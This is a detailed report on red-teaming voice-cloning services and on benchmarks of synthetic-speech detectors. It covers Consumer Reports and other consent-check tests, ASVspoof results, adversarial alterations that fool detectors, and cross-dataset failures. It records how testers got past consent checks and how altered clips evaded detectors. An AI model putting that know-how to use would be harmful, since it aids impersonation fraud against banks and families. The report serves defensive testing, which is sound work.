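Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, from March 2025, is the best-known outside assessment of cloning services. The American consumer organization chose six companies and tried to clone the voice of one of its employees from existing recordings. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, it also read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions, which not all of them answered.

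Four companies fell short because they only required users to declare that they had the legal right to clone a voice. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let the researchers proceed once they had ticked a box or done something similar. The table also includes prices from NBC Miami and sign-up requirements reported by Claburn in The Register.

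| Company | Consent check in March 2025 | Sign-up and cost |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Declaration only | $5 |
| Speechify | Declaration only | Name and email; free |
| PlayHT | Declaration only | Name and email; free |
| Lovo | Declaration only | Name and email; free |
| Resemble AI | Recording made in real time | $1 |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Name and email; free |

NBC includes Resemble AI among five companies with safeguards that are easy to bypass, because Consumer Reports got past its safeguards too. Consumer Reports gave Resemble AI some credit for trying. Descript's check was the strongest of the six, but Consumer Reports didn't consider it foolproof.

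Consumer Reports used one employee's voice, so it couldn't estimate a failure rate, but when a service has no check at all, a single accepted request is enough to show it. The 3/*n* rule matters only when a safeguard exists and seems to work.

A consent tick-box doesn't verify anything, so there is little to test. It may still be useful after the fact, since a customer who lied has made a false declaration in writing and broken the terms of service. The tester should find out whether the company stores the declaration with the voice and could trace it to a real person.

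#### Spoken consent

The main alternative is to have the voice's owner consent aloud. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a simple version. A language model writes a new sentence of about 20 words in which the speaker agrees to the use of a named cloning model. The speaker reads it into a microphone, and the cloner starts only if speech recognition finds that the words match. In the demonstration, the same recording then serves as the sample for cloning, so the person who gives consent must be the person whose voice is cloned.

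Many services take the sample separately, so they must also check that both recordings come from the same speaker. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for such a check in the commercial Turkish text-to-speech system of the same name. For the system's higher-quality "professional" clones, the speaker has 15 minutes to read a random sentence drawn from about three million. The system checks the words and compares the speaker embedding of the reading with that of the uploaded recordings. It wrongly rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of pairs of recordings from different speakers.

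These are good numbers, but they rest on only 13 speakers. The 0.45% means the system accepted about 11 of 2,460 pairs of recordings. Thirteen people form only 78 pairs of speakers, and one or two pairs who sound alike could account for all 11 acceptances. The 0.5% must be some kind of estimate rather than a count, because a single rejection among the 84 same-speaker pairs would already be 1.2%.

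The more serious gap is that this test used other people speaking normally as impostors and included no voice clones. Saygili and colleagues partly anticipate clones, since their service refuses to generate any consent sentence that a speaker has yet to read, but this blocks only speech from their own service. Hugging Face also concedes that synthetic speech could pass its check. A test of spoken consent therefore has to measure separate error rates for wrong words, wrong speakers and synthetic readings. Catching synthetic readings requires a detector that works on speech from generators it wasn't trained on.

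In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested Descript, Invideo AI and Veed, which all asked for a specific spoken statement. The researchers still got convincing clones of politicians in 99 of 120 tests. The tools blocked none of the 120 attempts, and the other 21 failed only because the clones weren't good enough.

A strong check also protects only the cloning route it covers. Alania-2's instant clones need just a short sample and no live reading, so the only safeguard is the user's word. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add a live reading. A tester should list every way to get a clone out of the product, including the API and the free trial, and try each one.

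People can also withdraw consent. In *HeyGen Voice* (2026), a video company promises verified consent and says that people can have their voices removed at any time. A tester can easily check the removal promise by having a volunteer agree to a clone and then withdraw consent, and recording how long the clone keeps working in both the main menu and saved projects.

#### Blocked voices

Some services compare each sample with a list of voices that nobody may clone. ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it blocks hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. Such a list protects only the people on it, as the case of the three EU politicians showed. The policy tracker ConductAtlas described the block in August 2026 as covering celebrities and other high-risk voices, so a retest could begin with those politicians.

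Testing should then move on to less famous people. In *V.O.I.C.E*, a talk based on 569 incidents and 2,221 Reddit discussions, Sharma and Dudas (2026) argue that risk depends on how exposed someone's voice is, how visible they are socially and what legal protection they have. By that standard, a regional bank's chief executive or a podcaster with a small audience is at risk, because they have hours of clear speech online and are probably not on any list of protected voices. The executives in the New York case were probably in a similar position.

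The test also has to count legitimate requests that the service wrongly refuses. Some people naturally sound like a famous actor, and politicians may want to dub their own speeches. The tester should include soundalike voices and report how often the service refuses them.

#### Identity and payment

Asking for identification or a bank card makes a customer easier to find later and makes it harder to return after a ban, but it doesn't prevent the customer from cloning a voice without consent. Consumer Reports recommended that companies collect card details and verify customers' identities.

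The tester should sign up with details that don't belong to a real person, ideally with the company's permission, and see how much they can do with the account. They should also check whether someone can open a new account after the company has closed their old one. Price alone is a weak barrier. ElevenLabs charged $5, and the fraudsters in the last section were after millions.

#### Screening the script

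A text filter can block a bomb threat or a demand for bail money. In the 2024 tests, Invideo AI at first blocked a statement about bomb threats at polling stations, but only for two of the eight politicians, and the researchers eventually got those recordings too. The final table shows no blocks for Invideo AI. A tester who recorded only the first response would have concluded that the filter worked.

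Even a reliable filter will miss scams with innocent wording, so the tester needs three sets of scripts: known scams, innocent-sounding lines from the same scams, and harmless texts that mention crime, such as a page from a thriller. The first set tests whether the filter works at all, the second how much it misses, and the third how often it blocks harmless text.

#### What has changed since 2025

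Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) is a second examination of Speechify, based on tests of its free and paid products. Law students at UCLA wrote the complaint, which is addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. The testers needed only an email address to open an account. Cloning now requires a paid plan, starting at $19 a month, but a voice cloned on a paid plan also worked in the free product.

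Speechify has also added a script for the user to read aloud, which looks like a consent check. The testers report that the service accepted a recording that didn't match the script. It cloned both Joe Biden and someone who wasn't famous, and the Biden clone repeated the message from the New Hampshire robocall. The service also gave no warning when it read out well-known scams, including a boss asking for gift cards and a grandchild in jail.

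These are one side's allegations, and the complaint doesn't say how many attempts the testers made or whether any failed. But anyone with an account could easily check the claims. If they are right, Speechify has more visible safeguards than it did in 2025 but offers roughly the same protection.

The evidence on ElevenLabs is less clear. The company told Consumer Reports that it also screens customers and uses a "voice CAPTCHA", a test of whoever submits the voice. According to ConductAtlas, ElevenLabs loosened its written consent rule in May 2026 by changing "explicit prior consent" to "consent", and the policy doesn't specify what form consent must take. Only a new test would show what the product itself accepts.

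### Deciding whether a clone succeeded

All these tests depend on someone being able to tell whether the output sounds like the target. In the 2024 study, the researchers judged this themselves and marked 22 of the 240 recordings as unconvincing. Another team might have marked more or fewer.

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same person. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, 41% of the responses were "different people". When both were real recordings of the same speaker, made on different occasions, the figure was 31%, only 10 points lower. A tester who asks listeners only about clones will underestimate how good the clones are, so the test also needs pairs of genuine recordings.

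Software that compares speaker embeddings scores similarity instantly and costs less than hiring listeners. But the best of the eleven models that Tang and Groh tried explained only 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' judgments. It makes sense to use software to sort a large number of outputs and people to judge the ones near the threshold.

The result also depends on who is listening. In about 78% of the judgments, the listener hadn't identified the speaker, who was always an American celebrity. Those listeners were more like an accounts clerk who has never met the chief executive than a mother who knows her child's voice. People are better at matching voices they know, so a clone that most strangers accept might fail with family, although panic and a bad phone line could offset that advantage. For the family scenario, volunteers' own relatives would be better judges than strangers.

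### Languages other than English

Most of these safeguards depend partly on the language being spoken. Checking spoken consent requires speech recognition, and where recognition is poor, the service will either turn away honest customers or loosen the check. Hugging Face's demonstration works only in English. Saygili and colleagues trained their own speech recognizer for Turkish, which few companies would do for every language they offer.

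The generators vary too. Alania-2 was weak at making a speaker recorded in English talk in Turkish. Its similarity score was 0.41, against 0.64 for a larger model trained on the same data. A red team that tested only this combination would find little to worry about in Alania-2 and more in the larger model, but it would not learn much about how well either model reproduces a Turkish speaker's voice in Turkish.

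Pooling the languages hides these differences, as OpenAI's single figure for everything outside English may have done. But separate figures require many more attempts. If a team spreads 300 attempts evenly over the 45 languages that GPT-4o's testers spoke, each language gets six or seven, and even seven attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in three. A team with a limited budget would do better to choose a handful of languages, test each one properly, and list the others as untested. It should start with languages in which the product has many customers but the company has few staff, because the company is unlikely to notice failures in those languages by accident.

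## Which generators to test: the ASVspoof contests since 2015

Once a tester has cloned a voice with a product, they need to know whether a detector would recognize the clone as synthetic. An error rate for that product alone is hard to interpret. If a detector has an equal error rate (EER) of 9% on the product's speech, that speech may be unusually easy to detect, or the detector may do that well on everything. To find out which, the tester must also test the detector on speech from other generators, and the choice of generators can change the answer.

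The ASVspoof contests are the best evidence on how to choose which generators to test. In each edition, the organisers give teams labelled recordings for building detectors, then score the detectors on unlabelled recordings. The scored recordings have included speech from generators missing from the training data in every edition except 2017, which covered only replayed speech.

| Edition | Genuine speakers | Attacks | What was new | Lowest EER |
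|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 106 | 10 generators, 5 of them absent from training | Shared data and rules | 1.2% |
| 2017 | 42 | Replayed recordings only | Phones and loudspeakers in ordinary rooms | 6.7% |
| 2019 | About 100 | 17 generators, 11 of them absent from training; simulated replay | Neural generators | 0.2% on generated speech |
| 2021 | About 100, plus 26 in one task | A wider mix of generators; replay | Phone transmission, compression, a deepfake task | 1.3% on phone audio, 15.6% on deepfakes |
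| Fifth (2024) | About 1,900 | 32, of which 16 only in the scored set | Home recordings, attacks designed to mislead detectors, pretrained models | 8.6% without pretrained models, 2.6% with them |

The last column doesn't measure progress, because every edition had a different test set. The organisers also changed how they calculated the EER. In 2015 they calculated one for each generator and averaged them, while in 2017 they calculated a single EER from all the recordings pooled together.

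### The early editions

Sixteen teams entered the 2015 contest. *ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) reports that the winner had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.4% on the five generators in the training data and 2.0% on the five new ones. Another team's EER was 0.003% on the known generators but 5.2% on the new ones, so doing well on known generators was a poor guide to performance on new ones. The organisers also note that the lowest error on new generators was 671 times the lowest on known ones, but those two figures come from different teams, and the winner's error was only about five times as high on new generators as on known ones.

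One generator, labelled S10, accounted for much of the detectors' error. Some detectors had error rates near 50% on it, which is no better than guessing. An average can hide such a failure, since a detector with no errors on nine generators and a 50% error rate on the tenth averages only 5%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the error rate on the most effective attack may be more representative than the average, because fraudsters are likely to concentrate on whatever works.

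S10 was MaryTTS, an open-source system of the older kind that joins recorded pieces of the target's speech. *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy* (2016) found that it was the hardest of the five new generators to detect, whatever features or classifier the detector used. The likely reason is that the other nine generators all built their sound with a vocoder, and eight of them used the same one, STRAIGHT. Detectors could do well by learning the traces of a vocoder, and MaryTTS left none. The other four new generators were therefore not very different, for detection purposes, from the five known ones.

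Researchers later got much better at detecting S10. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector with an EER of 0.26% on S10 and 0.05% on average. By then the organisers had released the correct labels, so researchers knew which generator to work on.

The 2017 contest included no generators, so it offers little guidance on which ones to test. It tested whether detectors could spot a recording played back through a loudspeaker, and 49 teams entered. The best team's detector had an equal error rate of 6.7%, and the runner-up's had 12.3%. Sahidullah and colleagues, who helped organise the 2015 and 2017 contests, concluded that spoofing detection was still unsolved and that detectors needed to cope better with unfamiliar attacks.

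The 2019 contest was the first to include both generated and replayed speech, as separate tasks. The generators included neural systems such as WaveNet. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that 62 teams entered and that the top entries beat the organisers' own detectors, often by a wide margin, but that a few attacks largely determined the results. The paper therefore gives scores for the worst attack as well as for all attacks together. MaryTTS was used again, but this time the training data included speech from it.

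The 2021 contest used speech sent over phone networks and added a task on detecting deepfakes of the kind people post online. Some of the deepfakes came from voice conversion contests, with different speakers and recording conditions. The organisers concluded that detectors performed fairly well on compressed speech but poorly on speech from a new source.

### The fifth edition

The contest ran in 2024 with 53 teams, and Wang and colleagues published the full results in January 2026. Earlier editions had relied mostly on recordings of about 100 people reading in a sound-treated studio. This one used audiobooks that 1,922 volunteers had recorded at home on their own equipment, which are closer to the speech a fraudster could find online.

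The organisers put eight attacks in the training set, eight in a development set for checking unfinished detectors, and 16 in the evaluation set that decided the ranking. Nine of the 16 were ordinary generators, and the other seven had an extra step designed to mislead software.

None of the 16 attacks appeared in the training data, but some were less familiar than others. Nine were variants of attacks in the development set or built on them, judging by the descriptions in Wang and colleagues' paper on the database. All eight training generators were zero-shot text-to-speech systems that used a neural vocoder called HiFi-GAN. Six of the nine ordinary generators in the evaluation set also used HiFi-GAN, and two used a vocoder derived from it. The ninth, labelled A19, was MaryTTS again and had no vocoder.

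#### Closed and open conditions

Teams could enter under two sets of rules. In the closed condition, they could train detectors only on the supplied data, which makes comparisons between detector designs fairer. In the open condition, they could also use other recordings and large pretrained speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, as long as these didn't overlap with the speakers or recordings in the evaluation set. Detectors built under the open condition are closer to what a company would build.

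The open rules lowered error rates substantially. In the full rankings, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, the best EER was 8.6% in the closed condition and 2.6% in the open one. The median, excluding the organisers' own detectors, fell from about 24% to about 7%. One team that entered both conditions went from 26.2% to 3.4%. Another team used no pretrained model in either condition and had an EER of 9.2% in both, which placed it second in the closed condition and 26th in the open one.

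The pretrained models may not account for all of the gain, since teams could also add training data. The winning figures also overstate what a single detector can do. The best open entry combined six detectors, while the best entry known to use just one had an EER of 5.6% in the open condition and 23.6% in the closed condition. A tester who downloads one detector will probably get error rates closer to these.

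A low error in the contest doesn't guarantee a low error elsewhere either. When four of the leading open entries were tested on recordings from other collections, nearly all their EERs were above 10%. The next section covers this problem.

### The old generator and the new ones

In the closed condition, A19 was the hardest to detect of the eight attacks that Wang and colleagues compare in detail. It uses the same software as S10, the hardest attack to detect a decade earlier. The easiest of the eight were A21 and A29, both recent zero-shot systems. A29 is XTTS, a public model that clones voices in 16 languages.

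The explanation for S10 probably applies here too. The training data contained only neural text to speech, and a detector that learned the traces of a neural vocoder would find none in A19, because every sound in it came from a real recording of the target. The only signs of spoofing were at the joins. The organisers' two baseline detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, had EERs of 64% and 60% on A19. An EER above 50% means that the detector tended to score spoofed clips as more genuine than genuine ones.

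The teams had some warning, because the development set contained a simpler system that also joined pieces of recorded speech. AASIST had an EER of 79% on that system. But the closed rules allowed teams to use the development set only to check their detectors, not to train them.

In the open condition, A19 became one of the easiest attacks to detect. Pretrained models may have helped because they were trained on so much real speech that they could pick out unnatural joins. Some teams may also have already trained on the same generator, since the open rules allowed data from earlier contests and the 2019 training data included MaryTTS. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

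The hardest attack in the open condition was A28, a version of the zero-shot system YourTTS that anyone can download. For each attack, Wang and colleagues report an error score that combines false acceptances and false rejections, where 0 is perfect and a detector that accepts everything scores 1. The median score on A28 among the better half of the open entries was 0.33, while the winner scored 0.075 over all the attacks together. A19 in the closed condition and A28 in the open one were also the hardest attacks in the contest's second track, which combined detection with speaker verification.

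The development set also contained a version of YourTTS, labelled A14. AASIST's EER was 1.2% on A14 and 32% on A28. Compression explains some of the gap, since the organisers compressed much of the evaluation audio, but the EER on uncompressed A28 clips was still 23%. The speakers also differed. The most important difference may be that a contributor trained A14 on the limited data set aside for the contest, while A28 was the developers' own pretrained model, trained on data in three languages. The name "YourTTS" is therefore not enough to specify which generator to test.

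#### Natural speech isn't always harder to detect

Wang and colleagues tested whether clones that sound more natural are harder to detect. They used software that predicts how natural listeners would find a clip, treated its predictions as a detector's scores, and calculated the EER. In the table, a naturalness figure near 50% means that the software rated the generator's speech about as natural as genuine speech, and a low figure means that it rated the speech clearly worse. The other two columns give the EERs of the baseline detectors, which were trained only on the supplied data.

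| Generator | Type | Naturalness | RawNet2 | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A19 (MaryTTS) | Joined recordings | 13% | 64% | 60% |
| A28 (YourTTS) | Zero-shot text to speech | 56% | 39% | 32% |
| A26 | Voice conversion with background noise kept in | 21% | 42% | 31% |
| A25 (DiffVC) | Voice conversion | 9% | 30% | 21% |
| A22 (ToucanTTS) | Zero-shot text to speech | 30% | 25% | 18% |
| A21 (ToucanTTS) | Zero-shot text to speech, different pitch control | 37% | 26% | 17% |
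| A17 (ZMM-TTS) | Zero-shot text to speech | 43% | 23% | 16% |
| A24 | Voice conversion | 33% | 24% | 13% |
| A29 (XTTS) | Zero-shot text to speech | 50% | 18% | 9% |

The software rated XTTS and YourTTS about as natural as real people, yet XTTS was the easiest for both detectors to catch and YourTTS was among the hardest. MaryTTS sounds much worse and was the hardest to catch. Wang and colleagues say that lower-quality speech was easier to detect, with some exceptions. Among these nine generators, though, the correlation between naturalness and AASIST's error is about −0.45, so the more natural ones were if anything easier to detect. Without MaryTTS, the correlation is about −0.1, which is close to zero.

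Nine generators are too few to establish a rule, and the organisers didn't recruit listeners to check the software's ratings. The table also covers only two detectors, both with limited training data. In the open condition, the hardest attack to detect had the highest naturalness score, so naturalness may matter more once a detector can recognise cruder faults. Still, a developer can't assume that making a model sound better makes it harder to detect, or that an old, robotic-sounding system is safe to leave out of a test.

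The table also shows how much the reported error rate depends on which generators a tester chooses. AASIST's EER averages 24% over all nine generators, but a tester who used only three of them could correctly report an average as low as 13% or as high as 41%.

The table is not a fair ranking of the generators, however, because the organisers let contributors tune their systems to be harder to detect, and some put more effort into this than others. Wang and colleagues say they can't reliably estimate how much tuning each attack received.

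### Attacks designed to mislead detectors

Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks altered generated speech to mislead software. Three targeted detectors, three targeted speaker verification, and one targeted both.

The clearest comparison is between A17 and A18, which is A17's speech altered to fool detectors. AASIST's EER rose from 16% to 50%, so it could no longer tell the altered clips from genuine speech. The alteration was designed against AASIST, but it also raised RawNet2's EER from 23% to 58%. Keeping a detector secret may therefore give limited protection if the attacker can practise on a similar one.

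The effect varied. Another alteration aimed at detectors raised AASIST's EER from 7% to 33%, although some of that rise comes from the compressed audio in the evaluation set. The EER fell from 79% to 34% when a third alteration was applied to the development system that joined recorded pieces. AASIST had already been scoring that speech as more genuine than real recordings, and the change seems to have added something it could detect.

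The three attacks aimed at speaker verification raised the verification system's EER by between 10 and 19 percentage points, but only one of them also made the speech harder for the baseline detectors to catch. A bank that uses both verification and detection software should test both, because an attack on one may not affect the other.

Detectors did much better against these attacks in the open condition, as they did against the ordinary generators. The attacks were still harder to detect on average than ordinary text to speech or voice conversion, but by a much smaller margin than in the closed condition.

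The alterations also made the speech sound worse. The naturalness figure for A17 dropped from 43% to 9%, and all seven altered attacks had figures of 13% or less. In the fraud scenarios described earlier, the clone has to convince a person, and an accounts clerk might hang up on a voice that gets past the detector. The risk is greater where software alone makes the decision, as in an automated voice login.

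This is a reason for a red team to report such attacks separately from the ordinary generators. A combined average would depend on how many altered clips the team happened to include, and would hide whether the detector fails on unfamiliar generators or on deliberate attacks.

### Contests with a different design

In ASVspoof, the organisers choose the attacks in advance and the teams only build detectors. The Audio Deep Synthesis Detection contests (ADD), held in 2022 and 2023 with Chinese speech, also had a game in which some teams generated speech to fool detectors and others tried to detect it. This is closer to red teaming, because the attackers can react to the defence. ADD also included recordings in which only part of the speech was fake. A detector that does well on fully synthetic sentences could miss a single changed name or account number in an otherwise genuine recording.

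In the 2025 Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE), teams submitted their detectors for the organisers to run on hidden test recordings. The evaluation had separate tasks for unprocessed synthetic speech, synthetic speech after ordinary processing such as compression, and synthetic speech deliberately processed to evade detection. Separating the tasks makes it easier to see where a detector starts to fail. Hiding the recordings also prevents researchers from working on the one generator they know is causing trouble, as they could with S10.

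### Putting together a comparison set

A company testing a new voice model should choose comparison generators that work in different ways. It could easily learn less from ten zero-shot systems with similar vocoders than from four systems that have little in common. A reasonable minimum is the new model, its previous version, a current open model such as Qwen3-TTS, an older neural system such as YourTTS, a voice conversion system, and a system that joins pieces of recorded speech. The data from the fifth ASVspoof contest is a useful source of speech from older generators, but the contest took place in 2024, so the company has to add speech from more recent ones.

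Whether to include a system as old as MaryTTS depends on the purpose of the test. Few fraudsters would use it to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, because a listener can hear the joins between pieces of recorded speech. In a test for that kind of fraud, it is mainly useful for checking whether the detector has learned more than the traces of neural vocoders. MaryTTS is a more realistic threat to a voice login. In the fifth edition, the baseline verification system had an EER of 5% when the impostors were other people and 50% when they used MaryTTS (attack A19), the highest figure for any attack.

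The tester should publish an error rate for each generator alongside the average, and say which generator had the highest. Each generator needs enough clips for this, because with only 20 each, the differences between generators would mostly be due to chance. Even with 100 clips, a detector that misses 10 could plausibly have a true miss rate anywhere from about 5% to 17%, and the uncertainty is greater if the clips come from only a few speakers.

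Using more than one detector is also worthwhile, because a model that one detector catches easily may get past another. Wang and colleagues found that none of the top three closed entries was consistently best, and that their order sometimes reversed from one attack to another.

The tester then has to make sure that the files differ only in ways that matter. Before cleaning up the fifth edition's data, Wang and colleagues found that some generators always set the loudest point of a clip to the same level, and that some left shorter silences at the start and end than real speakers did. A detector could score well by using these clues, then fail as soon as someone changed the volume. In the development and evaluation sets, the organisers evened out the volume, trimmed the silences and cut the clips to between 4 and 10 seconds. They left the training set unchanged so that a detector that had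 learned to rely on such clues would score poorly on the other two sets. A company that exports its own model's speech straight from the product and downloads everything else from a public collection needs to do the same, or its results may reflect differences in file format instead of differences in the speech.

Finally, the contest data leaves out much of the speech that matters in fraud. ASVspoof has used only English, and the speech in the fifth edition is people reading audiobooks aloud. It doesn't include speech like an executive answering an employee's questions or a daughter crying on the phone. The tester should have each generator produce some of that speech too, and collect genuine recordings in the same style. Without the genuine recordings, a detector that flags every distressed voice as fake would appear to work.

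## Holding out generators: why detectors fail on new ones

The fifth ASVspoof contest kept the scored attacks out of the training data, but all the genuine speech came from the same kind of source, volunteers reading English audiobooks. In a fraud call, the speaker, microphone, phone line and generator may all be unfamiliar to the detector. Researchers imitate this with a cross-dataset test, in which they train a detector on one collection of recordings and test it on another that different people put together.

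### Testing on other people's recordings

Wang and colleagues ran such a test after the fifth contest. They invited the five best teams in the open condition to try their detectors on recordings from earlier ASVspoof contests and from In-the-Wild, a collection of clips of politicians and celebrities. All but the winner agreed. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed clips. The table gives each detector's equal error rate (EER) in percent.

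| Test recordings | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth contest | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 2015 contest | 10.8 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| 2019 contest, generated speech | 16.3 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 26.6 |
| 2021 contest, phone audio | 15.7 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| 2021 contest, deepfakes | 11.6 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 6.9 |

All but one of the EERs more than doubled. No team was best on every dataset, and T43 had the lowest error on In-the-Wild but the highest on the 2019 recordings.

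These detectors were built nine years after the 2015 contest, yet they averaged EERs of 10% to 12% even on its generators. The contest's winner, which had trained on the contest's data, averaged 1.2%.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues kept one detector design, based on wav2vec 2.0, and changed only the training data. They tested it on 14 collections, and this table includes seven of them.

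| Test recordings | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2019 | Trained on fifth | Trained on 2015 and fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 12.3 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2021 contest, deepfakes | 9.1 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Fifth contest | 19.6 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| FakeOrReal | 5.9 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| DFADD (diffusion and similar generators) | 21.0 | 15.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Codecfake (speech from neural codecs) | 36.5 | 34.1 | 21.7 | 25.9 |
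| ADD 2022, first track (Chinese) | 31.5 | 33.9 | 24.1 | 25.2 |
| All 14 collections pooled | 26.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 | 12.7 |

The fifth contest's data was the best single training set overall, though training on the 2015 data worked twice as well on FakeOrReal. Adding the 2015 data to the fifth contest's cut the EER on FakeOrReal by more than seven points, but it raised the EER on Codecfake by four points and made the detector slightly worse on the fifth contest's test. Training on all three contests gave a pooled EER of about 14%, so the extra data didn't help further.

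The two experiments also show that a contest score can be a poor predictor of performance on other data. The detector in the second table had an EER of 10.6% on the fifth contest's test, about three times that of the leading teams, but it did much better than any of them on In-the-Wild.

#### Where In-the-Wild came from

Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) created the In-the-Wild dataset for *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* because researchers had until then tested detectors almost entirely on ASVspoof data. They found 219 video and audio files online whose makers openly advertised them as deepfakes, such as one of Donald Trump reading Star Wars, and cut them into short clips. For each of the 58 speakers, they looked for genuine recordings with a similar style, mood and background noise. The dataset contains 17.2 hours of fake speech and 20.7 hours of real speech.

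They trained twelve detector designs on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on both collections. RawGAT-ST, the best on ASVspoof, had an EER of 1.2% there and 37% on In-the-Wild. A version of RawNet2 had the lowest EER on In-the-Wild, 34%, and many designs did no better than guessing. When they retrained RawNet2 on all of the ASVspoof 2019 data, including the part normally reserved for testing, its EER on In-the-Wild was still 33%.

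One detector had an EER of 91%, so it mostly scored the fakes as more genuine than the real speech. That would be unlikely if the detector had learned what synthetic speech sounds like in general.

In-the-Wild has limits as a test of fraud detection. Nobody made its clips to deceive a bank or a relative, and the fakes are now at least four years old.

### Tests with newer generators

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested more recent generators. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems (GPT-SoVITS, Bert-VITS2 and RVC) and trained a detector that combined XLS-R with AASIST on 30 of the speakers. Its EER was 0.83% on ten other speakers, but 24.8% on speech from eight newer text-to-speech systems that were missing from the training data.

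The second figure is based on only 326 clips, of which 169 were synthetic, or about 21 per system. The true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 32%. Most of the clips came from closed systems or public demonstrations, and developers tend to put their best samples in a demonstration. The genuine clips were also new to the detector, so the generators may not have caused all of the errors.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SynSFX*, separated the two causes, although with sound effects such as footsteps and rain instead of voices. They trained two detectors on clips from seven generators and five collections of real recordings, plus some speech. They then tested the detectors with an eighth generator, a different collection of real recordings, or both. The table gives the EERs in percent. EAT-AASIST is a version of AASIST built on a model for general audio.

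| Real recordings | Generators | AASIST | EAT-AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| New | Familiar | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Familiar | New | 34.3 | 27.5 |
| New | New | 37.2 | 32.2 |

Changing the real recordings made almost no difference, while changing the generator raised the EER by 25 to 31 points. The test used only one new generator, and another might have raised the EER less. But this design is much more informative than a single cross-dataset score, and a voice company could copy it with speech.

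#### ImageCLEF 2026

In most tests, the researcher chooses which generators the detector will face. The 2026 deepfake task of ImageCLEF, a yearly series of benchmark contests, left much of that choice to the competitors. In the first phase, teams cloned the voices of 16 English speakers from sample recordings. In the second, teams labelled 11,520 clips as real or fake, including some that other teams had made. The organisers supplied no training data, to discourage teams from building detectors that learn the fingerprints of particular generators.

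Correct labels on the other teams' fakes counted for 40% of the score, and correct labels on a held-back set of genuine recordings counted for another 40%. The remaining 20% came from the organisers' own fakes and a second genuine set. A detector that called every clip real would have scored 0.5. Nine of the fifteen entries scored below 0.6, and the median entry caught only 43% of the other teams' fakes. One entry caught 92% of them, but it also flagged more than 80% of the genuine recordings as fake.

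The winner scored 0.95 and caught every fake made by the teams. In *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) describe running each clip through four pretrained speech models, training a simple classifier on each model's output, and averaging the results. Choosing models that represented speech differently helped, but adjusting a single model's training or scores did not.

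This is a strong result, but the test was more familiar to the detector than it looks. The team trained it on 480 genuine recordings from the cloning phase and 2,400 fakes they had made during that phase, so it had already learned from the contest's own speakers and recording style. The team also ranked all the clips and cut the ranking at 960 instead of using a threshold set in advance. The published accuracies imply that each genuine set contained 480 clips, so 960 was exactly the number of genuine clips in the test. A bank couldn't match its cutoff to the number of genuine callers, because it doesn't know that number.

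Even with these advantages, the detector flagged 11.25% of the held-back genuine recordings as fake, which Kim and colleagues call the main obstacle to using it.

### Why detectors fail

There are three common explanations for why detectors fail on new generators. Newer synthetic speech may be harder to tell from real speech. Detectors may learn traces that only the generators in their training data leave. Or they may learn incidental features of how the data was assembled, such as the length of the silences. The differences matter to a tester because each explanation calls for a different remedy.

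#### Is the new speech harder?

Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, found a simple way to check. Write E(A→B) for the EER of a detector trained on collection A and tested on collection B. The rise in error when a detector moves from familiar to unfamiliar data then splits into two parts:

E(A→B) − E(A→A) = [E(B→B) − E(A→A)] + [E(A→B) − E(B→B)]

The first bracket, "hardness", is large if B is difficult even for a detector trained on B. The second, "difference", is the extra error from training on A instead. If new speech simply had fewer flaws to find, training on it wouldn't help much, and most of the rise in error would be hardness.

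They used ASVspoof 2019 as collection A and tested four detectors. The table shows the results for two of them, RawNet2 and a detector based on wav2vec 2.0, in percentage points of EER.

| Collection B | RawNet2: hardness | RawNet2: difference | wav2vec 2.0: hardness | wav2vec 2.0: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same clips cut to a quarter of a second | 30.4 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| 2021 phone audio, same generators | −0.6 | 15.9 | 0.6 | 11.2 |
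| 2021 deepfakes | −2.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| In-the-Wild | −6.4 | 47.0 | 0.1 | 30.2 |

Cutting the clips to a quarter of a second was a check on the method. Shorter clips contain less evidence for any detector, so hardness should have gone up, and it did. On In-the-Wild, hardness was close to zero or negative for all four detectors. RawNet2 did better when trained and tested on In-the-Wild than when trained and tested on ASVspoof.

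Müller and colleagues concluded that detectors fail on these collections almost entirely because the data differs from their training data. They argued that bigger models may therefore not solve the problem.

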